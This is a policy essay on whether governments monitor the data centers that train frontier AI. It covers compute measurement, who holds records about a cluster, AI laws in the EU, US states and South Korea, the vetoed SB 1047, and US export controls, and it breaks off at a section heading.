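# Monitoring Data Centers for Frontier AI: Why Few Governments Do It, and Whether Existing Laws Could

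## What monitoring a data center would mean

Data center monitoring means any arrangement by which a public authority learns that a cluster of AI chips exists, what hardware it holds, who uses it or what it computes. A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network links they need. Most do ordinary work such as hosting websites and storing company records. A small number contain clusters, which are sets of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one computation. Companies use these clusters to train and run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. During training, a model learns from data. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference.

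Lawmakers have begun to attach duties to large models, which gives them a reason to care about what happens in data centers. Suppose a law requires anyone who trains a model above a certain size to test it first for dangerous abilities. Regulators can punish a company that skips the test only if somebody outside the company knows that the training happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options, makes the broader point that nobody can verify or enforce size thresholds and reporting rules without some information about how companies use their chips. Until late 2023, the US government had very little such information. It typically learned of an advanced new model when the developer announced it to the public, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

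### Why frontier models need large clusters

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs an AI model. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models doubled roughly every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more chips.

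As developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model's average error on its training task falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. The laws have been reliable enough to justify very large investments, though they predict particular skills much less well, and some abilities have appeared suddenly.

The chips also have to be close together. They constantly exchange partial results during a training run, and distance slows the exchange, so developers usually put a cluster on one site. Running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, but serving many users takes thousands. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

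Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centers, finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Amazon owns the campus, and the AI developer Anthropic uses it. The campus's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average.

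### Measuring a training run

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP is the unit for the total work in a computation, and FLOP/s is the unit for how much of that work a machine can do each second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the compute in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed, and the length of a run follows from the two:

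time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run.

A cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would be about the size of the largest clusters in 2024. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the cluster peaks at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report runs of that size.

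By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In NVIDIA's published specifications for a 100-megawatt facility, 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips reach 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, or 4 × 10¹⁵ each. A company could therefore match the 100,000 H100s with 25,000 Rubins, which fit in about 350 racks.

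| Cluster | Number format | Peak FLOP/s | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100 | 16-bit | 1 × 10²⁰ | 29 |
| 40,000 Rubin | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 18 |
| 100,000 Rubin | 16-bit | 4 × 10²⁰ | 7 |
| 40,000 Rubin | 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ | 4 |

The last row poses a problem for anyone drafting a law, because the same 40,000 chips are more than four times as fast when they work with shorter, less precise numbers, and developers have been moving in that direction. In the 8-bit format, fewer than 6,000 Rubins reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A legal threshold in FLOP/s that doesn't specify the number format could therefore apply to a cluster of 25,000 chips or to one less than a quarter of that size, depending on which one is used.

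Electricity use isn't a stable measure of computing capacity either. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s need about 128 megawatts before cooling and networking. By NVIDIA's ratio, 25,000 Rubins could do the same work with about 63 megawatts.

Because chips differ so much in performance, Epoch measures the size of a site in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. In mid-2026 it projected that Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by the AI developer SpaceXAI, would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A single job using the whole site at 40% utilisation would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

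### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and a government could try to monitor any of these. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that four properties make compute the most practical one to monitor.

The computing power behind frontier AI is detectable because a frontier cluster fills an industrial building the size of several football fields, costs up to several billion dollars, and needs permits, cooling equipment and a large grid connection. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same processing power at once. Algorithms cannot be controlled this way because anyone who has downloaded a published method can copy it for free. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

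Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent. The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. NVIDIA designed over 90% of data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most AI training uses) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Counting other kinds of AI chip adds only a few designers. The sales database that The Decoder describes covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

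Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input high on any. These ratings are their own judgement, and several qualifications apply. An operator could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, at a cost. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model may eventually fit on unmonitored hardware. Some narrow models, in biology for instance, may already be dangerous at small scale. And if developers learn to spread one training run across many distant sites, a single conspicuous building will no longer be a reliable sign of a large run. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the size of a training run should serve as a filter that prompts closer inspection, not as a measure of danger in itself.

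Caputo (2025) raised a more direct challenge in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Caputo pointed to reports that its returns were diminishing, while developers were getting better results by letting finished models reason for longer before they answer. If progress comes from longer reasoning, a rule that applies above a set number of training FLOP will miss some of the models it was meant to cover. This is a much stronger argument against training thresholds than against monitoring clusters. Longer reasoning uses more chips at the inference stage, and Caputo himself lists inference compute among the inputs that regulators should monitor.

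### Four levels of monitoring

"Monitoring" covers four kinds of knowledge, and an authority can have one without the next.

The most basic thing to monitor is whether a facility exists. Outsiders can often learn this from public evidence, especially for the largest sites. Epoch AI uses company announcements, news reports, satellite imagery and permit files, and has counted 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Sites below about 100 megawatts are much harder to find. Epoch estimates in the notes to *Largest AI Data Center* that its database covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, though it looked for the biggest sites first and doubts that it has missed many of them.

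Monitoring would also cover the hardware inside. When Epoch does not know which chips a data center uses, it often estimates power from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or in the yard. Epoch says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity, because some chips do more computation per watt. New Carlisle leads the November 2026 ranking by power, but that month Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page described Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity. An authority with a right of entry could get better information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors jointly monitor the gates through which chips enter and leave, and install their own cameras in the server halls to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies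 chips.

Monitoring would also mean finding out who uses the machines. Most AI development uses chips that the developer rents over a network, so a data center's ownership records may not identify the company training the model. A site can also have several users at once.

The hardest thing to learn is the workload, the job a cluster is running. Power use alone does not identify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulation, molecular modelling and financial modelling can produce the same heavy, sustained demand as AI training. Examining the chips in their ordinary state helps little, since they receive a stream of very low-level instructions. Engineers are still developing tools that would let an outsider learn more without exposing a customer's secrets.

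Billing records partly solve this problem. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they know how much compute each customer has bought and can work out the most computation the customer could have done with it. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days gets about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Even 100% utilisation, which is impossible in practice, would give only 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the authority could rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP run without knowing anything else about the job.

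### Whom an authority could ask

Knowledge about a cluster is often split among several companies. The building owner holds the land and the structure. In colocation, an operator runs a building that it owns or leases, and its tenants own the servers inside. A compute provider rents processing power to others, usually as a cloud service, and may be a tenant in someone else's building. Some developers own their clusters and have no outside landlord or cloud supplier.

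| Party | What it controls | What its own records are likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Land, structure, often the grid connection | That the site exists, its power capacity, who leases it |
| Colocation operator | Power, cooling and physical access | Which tenants occupy which halls, and how much electricity each draws |
| Tenant | The servers in its own space | Number and type of chips |
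| Compute provider | Chips and customer accounts | Hardware, customers' names, chip-hours per customer |
| Developer with its own cluster | Chips and software | All of the above, and the workload |

The combinations of owner and user vary in Epoch AI's database. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site. At Abilene, Texas, Oracle is the owner and OpenAI the user. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, whose owner, SpaceXAI, is a competing developer. On the Start Campus site at Sines in Portugal, the owner is Nscale and the user is Microsoft, which also runs a cloud business, so the model running on those chips could belong to a third company. For some large sites, including QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, Epoch lists neither an owner nor a user.

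If a law requires the wrong party to report, the report can be accurate but nearly useless. A colocation operator can report that a tenant draws 80 megawatts without knowing whether the tenant is training a model or serving one. When a developer rents its compute, the provider comes closest to being a single source of information, because it knows both the hardware and the customer. But a law that binds only compute providers leaves out every cluster that a developer keeps for itself.

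### What a 2024 survey of US law concluded

In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published the broadest attempt to match existing US statutes to this problem, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from an ideal regime in which the US government would track and license both the hardware for making frontier models and the creation of the models, and would license their dissemination.

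Bullock and colleagues then ask whether the executive branch could build such a licensing system without a new act of Congress, and their short answer is no. Presidents do not normally create licensing systems for transformative technologies without the legislature, and in their view normally should not. Each existing statute also covers only part of what the system would need. They sort the possible legal powers into eleven groups and rank them by likely usefulness. Near the top are the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. Further down are foreign investment review, atomic energy law, copyright, antitrust and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons. They deliberately include unlikely options, and they decline to estimate whether any use would survive a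 lawsuit, because that would depend on the details.

The verdict is persuasive for licensing, but licensing requires much more power than monitoring because the agency must be able to forbid model creation, not just find out about it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* marks each of its eleven groups of authorities by the aims it might serve. Five might help track hardware: the Defense Production Act, emergency powers, funding conditions, foreign investment review and antitrust. Antitrust is included only because regulators could choose not to act against companies that agree to monitor one another. Export controls, which rank second overall, are marked only for licensing.

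The "no" therefore doesn't rule out more limited tracking. Tracking hardware requires information about a data center's existence and equipment, while tracking creation also requires information about its users and workloads. Existing law might plausibly provide enough information to track hardware but not creation. The survey also covers only the United States, predates the legal changes of 2025 and 2026, and leaves out energy reporting and most cybersecurity law, which provide some of the more ordinary information about data centers.

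### Five questions for any statute

Whether a given law would help a monitor depends on its details, and five questions bring out the ones that matter.

1. Whom does it bind? A duty on landlords, on cloud companies or on exporters reaches a different set of the parties above, and a developer that owns its cluster may fall outside all three.

2. What triggers it? The duty might begin at a number of FLOP/s, a number of megawatts, a foreign customer, a sale abroad or a letter from an agency. Physical triggers drift. A 100-megawatt rule written for H100s would today let through a cluster with more than twice the computing power it had in view.

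3. What does it reveal? The answer may stop at the existence of a site or go as far as the workload. Frequency matters here as well, since a one-time survey ages quickly when the largest site doubles in capacity every seven months.

4. Who can check the answer? Satellite images and power records can test a claim about a building, within limits. With a typical error of up to 1.4 times, Epoch's method would probably expose a company that declared half its capacity and would not expose one that left out a tenth. Claims about users and workloads are much harder to test from outside.

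5. What is the penalty? A company can escape a condition on federal funding by declining the money. A fine that would ruin a small firm may be a minor expense for the owner of a site worth several billion dollars, while the loss of a license to buy or export chips would stop its business.

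## Why few governments have worked it out

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, but mostly through the companies that develop the models. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have each passed a law with extra duties for very large models. None of these laws places a safety duty on a company merely for owning a data center or renting out the chips inside.

### What the AI laws require

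The EU's AI Act probably gives a regulator the most information about compute. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. It must also document the amount of computation and the length of the training run, and protect the model's physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission can therefore find out how large a run was, but the required documentation doesn't include the cluster's location, owner or chip type, and a cloud company that hosts the run has no duty to confirm the provider's figures.

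*California SB 53* (2025) is a transparency law for frontier developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million, which must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they make it available, but a report published at release comes too late to alert anyone to the training run.

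New York's RAISE Act similarly requires safety plans and incident reports from large developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires risk management for systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Its article on AI data centers directs the government to promote their construction.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who carries the duties for large models | Duty on a separate cluster operator |
|---|---|---|---|
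| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Model provider | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developer | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developer | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | AI business responsible for the system | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developer | Customer checks, access logs, ability to shut down |

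The vetoed bill in the last row, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, is an example of what a duty on clusters might look like. It would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would also have had to log the time and IP address of each access, keep its records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The state attorney general could have requested the records.

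SB 1047 would have revealed who was using large clusters and, to some extent, why, but it would have left large gaps. A developer that owns its cluster has no customers to check, so only the bill's separate duties on developers would have applied to it. The cluster provisions also would have created no register of sites, so the attorney general would have had to know which operators to ask.

A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an early version defines a cluster as networked machines with a peak of at least 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations per second". The definition doesn't specify a number format, so it has the ambiguity described in the previous section.

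The penalties for cluster operators were small as well. An operator faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 H100s for 29 days, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, would cost about $139 million. The maximum first penalty would be less than 0.05% of that. Developers, by contrast, faced up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

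Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting chiefly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might miss dangerous smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which revived the earlier bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but not its customer checks for private clusters. Supporters celebrated the revival of CalCompute in the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025).

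### A large literature and few statutes

Researchers have given data center monitoring far more attention than legislatures have, as the surveys and proposals in the previous section suggest. Some proposals go much further than monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is central to their plan because the parties would not trust one another.

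Most of this work on data center monitoring proposes something new, such as a treaty, a chip feature or a licensing agency. Much less of it examines which data center operators a government's existing statutes bind. Bullock and colleagues did this for the United States in 2024, but they were considering licensing rather than monitoring.

### Few hosts, and competition to become one

One simple explanation for why so little law exists is that most countries have no frontier cluster to monitor. By Epoch AI's measures, the site with the most power and the site with the most computing capacity are both in the United States. A government without such a site can still regulate the companies that sell models to its citizens, which may help explain why the EU and South Korea wrote laws about developers. But a lack of clusters can't explain why the United States has so little law. The federal government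 briefly required reports on large clusters under a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

Governments that want data centers also have a motive not to burden them. In November 2026, Trump urged the Senate to pass an energy and permitting bill, warning that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want" (The Standard, *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*). Local officials feel similar pressure. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio described local governments as "desperate for revenue" after state and federal cuts (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

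In *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities*, a review for Tech Policy Press, Bernard (2025) examined more than 300 proposed and enacted bills from Congress and state legislatures, covering the 2025 session and the one before it. Of these, 131 increased incentives for data centers. Arkansas, for example, extended a tax break to smaller facilities and more kinds of equipment. Support crossed party lines, and over 60% of the incentive bills had at least one Democratic sponsor.

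The same review also shows that competition is only part of the explanation. Another 160 bills reduced incentives or addressed problems that data centers cause. Some states attached conditions to the money they offered. A 2024 Illinois law extended the deadline for a tax break but required more jobs, higher standards of electricity and water efficiency, and an electricity rate that covers any cost the data center would otherwise pass on to other customers. A legislature that can demand all this in return for a tax break could also demand a count of the chips, but Bernard describes no bill that did.

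### Electricity, water and tax

Legislators paid attention to other aspects of data centers. In Bernard's review, 59 bills tried to limit the costs that data centers impose on the electricity system, and over 60% of those had a Republican sponsor. Commissions or studies of the effects on the economy, the grid and water supplies were proposed in 55 bills. Some bills would have required regular reports, and an Oregon proposal would have published each data center's water and electricity use on a public website. Bernard mentions no bill about who uses the servers or what they compute.

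The review dates from August 2025, and the federal bills of 2026 had much the same focus. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act is among the most demanding. As Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, operators would have to disclose the following to the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency:

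- who owns the facility
- how much energy and water it uses, and which supply costs could reach other utility customers
- whether the owners have signed secrecy agreements with public officials
- whether union workers helped build it
- whether it stands within 1,000 feet of a school, national park, hospital or home

A company that failed to report could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, many times the penalty for a cluster operator's first violation under SB 1047. With this information, an agency could identify a site's owner and estimate its size from its power use. It still wouldn't know which chips the site held, which tenant was using them or for what.

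Other proposals would reveal less. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Data Center Transparency Act, from a Republican and a Democratic senator, would have two federal agencies publish nationwide figures for water, energy and emissions, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*. A monitor could learn almost nothing about any one cluster from national totals.

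Voters had given legislators good reason to concentrate on these costs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, a majority described AI and data centers as very important in deciding whom to support. Residents can see higher electricity bills and hear cooling fans, and neither depends on which company rents the chips. In September, before the election, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs, while no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

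The explanation with the most direct evidence is that legislators treated data centers as large consumers of power and water. They wrote hundreds of bills about data centers and were willing to require disclosure, sometimes with heavy fines.

Secrecy adds to the problem. Bernard notes that developers sometimes require local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements. The officials who approve a site may therefore know more about it than any national agency but not be free to share what they know. Landsman and two colleagues have introduced a bill aimed at these agreements. They wrote it for local residents, but it could also help a monitor.

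### Divided responsibility

A data center falls under many agencies. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of the chips, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate electricity markets, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollution. Telecommunications and security agencies have their own interests. Each agency can learn something about a site, but none is responsible for combining that information.

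Congress divides responsibility in a similar way. Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced their transparency bill alongside another that would give communities expert advice on data centers. The Senate sent one to its environment committee and the other to its energy committee. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January 2027, had still not ruled out a select panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

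Agencies may also lack the means to do more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that BIS has not received the funding it needs to enforce the chip controls properly, even though those controls have often had bipartisan support. BIS also works with outdated computer systems. An agency in this position is unlikely to volunteer for a new monitoring task.

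These divisions probably delay a coherent policy, but it is harder to show that they caused the gap. SB 1047 got through a legislature by giving enforcement to a single office, the attorney general's, and failed for a different reason.

### The argument that compute is the wrong target

Some scholars think governments have been right to leave clusters alone. One of their arguments is that compute thresholds become less accurate as training methods change. Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, shares Caputo's concern about reasoning models and adds that developers now change models almost weekly after training. A future model might learn continuously, which would make it hard to say when its training had ended.

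These doubts do not explain the gap in existing law very well. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all adopted compute thresholds anyway, but used them to decide which models to regulate and put the duties on developers.

Ball's wider objection is to using compute as the basis for governing AI domestically. This objection is more serious, because it would count against duties on clusters even if someone found a perfect threshold. He concedes that frontier AI depends on compute and that chips are easier to track than software, and he thinks US export controls on chips have worked reasonably well so far.

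Governments have mainly used control over compute to deny it to adversaries, and Ball argues that it makes no sense for a government to deny compute to its own economy. He also thinks such controls tend to spread. The United States began in 2022 by restricting a narrow range of products for China. Chips then reached China through smuggling and legal loopholes, and within about two years officials had proposed rules for large data centers and advanced chips around the world. Each new restriction gives other countries another reason to build their own chips, which would eventually make the controls useless.

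A domestic regime could instead look for harmful activity on the chips themselves. Ball sees one advantage in this, which is that developers of open-weight models would not have to monitor their users, something they cannot do because anyone can download and run the models. But he thinks the risks are too great, because a mandatory monitoring feature would at the very least be a security weakness in every frontier chip, and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing. He cites the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, which at least partly exploited access that the law required for police wiretaps.

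Such surveillance could also lead people to hide their AI work. People can already run capable models on their own computers, and groups have trained modest ones on machines spread across many locations.

Ball's last point is that only the developer can take the main responsibility for any of the seven tasks he thinks governance should encourage. These include checking training data for security problems, making models resistant to manipulation, watching for illicit requests and giving models to the government for testing before release. He would therefore regulate the frontier companies themselves, covering all their models and internal practices. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

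Ball makes an exception for data centers. He approves of a proposal to offer large clusters faster federal permits in return for strict cybersecurity, calling it "eminently achievable". So he doesn't object in principle to rules for data centers, provided their aim is limited.

### The case for monitoring clusters anyway

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) provided much of the answer to Ball a year before his paper. It separates three things a government might do with compute: gain visibility into who develops and uses large AI systems, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, or enforce rules, for instance by blocking a dangerous training run. Ball's complaints about denial apply to steering and enforcement but have much less force against visibility.

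Visibility also doesn't require a back door in the chip. Data center operators already know how many chips a customer uses, and Heim and colleagues point out that they can also see how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. Traffic can help distinguish training from inference, because a cluster serving users needs a constant connection to them, while a cluster in training usually reads data stored on site. Heim and colleagues would apply customer checks only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute, so the checks would barely affect ordinary consumers.

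They also concede several of the critics' points, including the problems of better algorithms and small specialised models described in the previous section. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. A rule that covered every model of that size would cover many harmless ones. They write that "some things are better ungoverned". Intrusive monitoring could leak commercial secrets, and officials or companies could abuse control over compute.

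They respond that the most capable models will continue to need the most compute for as long as scaling keeps improving them. Even if last year's abilities become cheap, only a few organisations will be able to afford this year's, so a monitor can concentrate on those organisations. Heim and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing, review thresholds regularly, limit what regulators could request and give companies access to the courts. For most harms they prefer penalties after the event, and they reserve advance controls for harms too large for any company to compensate.

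I think Ball has the stronger argument against surveillance inside the chip and against making compute the foundation of a whole regulatory system. A record of chip-hours doesn't show whether a developer has checked its training data or made its model hard to misuse. But his objections don't rule out a modest duty to report large clusters and their main customers, and his own certification scheme could benefit from one. A certifier has to rely heavily on what the developer tells it. Records from a separate compute provider would let it check whether the developer had left out a large training run. They might also reveal a company that had never applied for certification. Ball could answer that so few firms work at the frontier that everyone already knows who they are. That is a fair reply for the famous companies, but it is less reassuring about a run that someone is trying to hide.

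### The letter, the pledges and the accord of 2026

Pressure for some means of controlling frontier AI grew quickly in 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The review covers models that are finished or nearly finished.

In late July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier of automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The letter mentions existing work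 on monitoring "frontier model releases" but makes no specific request about data centers.

Companies and countries are unlikely to slow AI development unless they can see that their rivals have done the same. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wanted a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Counting model releases would be a poor way to verify such a deal, because a developer could keep training and delay the release. Inspectors would need to know about the computing clusters used for training.

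The pledges that followed in September concerned access to developers. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These evaluators might learn a great deal about a developer's training runs, including those on rented chips, depending on the access the developer granted. The pledges create no duty for the landlord or the cloud company, and they cannot reveal a cluster whose user has made no pledge.

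On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developer intends, during training and deployment.
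2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees any repairs.

The signatories include some of the companies best placed to report on clusters. NVIDIA designs most of the chips, Google rents out compute as well as developing models, and Meta and SpaceXAI own very large sites. But the published commitments cover models and the controls around them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, which does not commit the companies to disclose a site, a chip count or a customer. The auditors report to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. An auditor who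 examined controls "during training" might well need cluster records, but the government would have no right to the findings.

After the midterms, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies and data centers when they take control of Congress in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. These proposals again focus on the developer. The 2026 federal measure most directly relevant to rented compute came from trade law. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers.

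## Export controls on chips and models

The November rule amends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers and which cover trade in goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A company that needs a license under the EAR has to explain what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS can withhold permission until it gets a satisfactory answer. This gives BIS a lot of leverage over companies that want to put AI chips in data centers abroad, such as in Malaysia, but almost none over companies that want to put them in data centers in the United States.

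### Who needs a license

The EAR define "item" and "export" broadly. Bullock and colleagues explain that software and data can be items, and that a company can export something without sending it anywhere, for example by showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The regulations also cover reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country" transfers, in which an item stays in the same foreign country but its user or use changes. They also cover some products made entirely abroad, if the manufacturer relied on US technology or equipment. Without that provision, the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan could fall outside the regulations. Published software is generally exempt, so the EAR place few limits on models that anyone can download.

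The most familiar controls depend on the item and its destination. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips generally fall under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Until November 2026, exporting either to about 40 countries required a license, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exports anywhere in the world also required one if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

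Other controls depend on the user. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and individuals that nobody may supply without a license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that allegedly tried to obtain US products to support China's military modernization.

In the early 1990s, the government added "catch-all" controls for ordinary products that appear on no control list but that weapons makers might find useful. An exporter needs a license for any item that it knows will help somebody develop, make or use a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Similar controls cover some military uses. CSET explains that knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability", and that an exporter that deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. An exporter that notices something odd about a deal must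 resolve its suspicions before it ships.

A related control covers what US citizens, residents and companies do, whether or not they export anything. They need a license to support a foreign weapons program in any way, including by performing a service. In October 2022, BIS used this power to stop them from helping to make advanced chips in China.

All these controls rely on the exporter to recognise that it needs a license. BIS can also impose a license requirement directly, by telling a particular company that a planned transaction might lead to a prohibited use. The requirement takes effect at once, even for a product that the company's competitors can ship freely, and BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. These notices are called "is informed" letters, although BIS can deliver one orally. On August 26, 2022, BIS used one to require NVIDIA to get a license for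 certain chips going to China and Russia.

General rules are slower. BIS restricted the same class of chips for everyone that October. NVIDIA then sold modified versions of its A100 and H100 in China that fell just outside the limits, and BIS did not restrict those chips until October 2023. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised to control any further redesign "the very next day".

| Basis for requiring a license | Example | Who has to notice the transaction |
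|---|---|---|
| Item and destination | AI chips going to Malaysia, since November 2026 | Exporter |
| End user | Sales to Cambricon | Exporter |
| End use | Chips for a missile program | Exporter, if it knows or should suspect |
| Activity of a US person | An American engineer helping to make advanced chips in China | The US person |
| "Is informed" letter | NVIDIA, August 2022 | BIS |

The last column matters most for a monitor. A rule based on item and destination brings in applications from companies BIS has never heard of, while an "is informed" letter can only go to a company BIS already knows about.

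### What BIS can learn from a license

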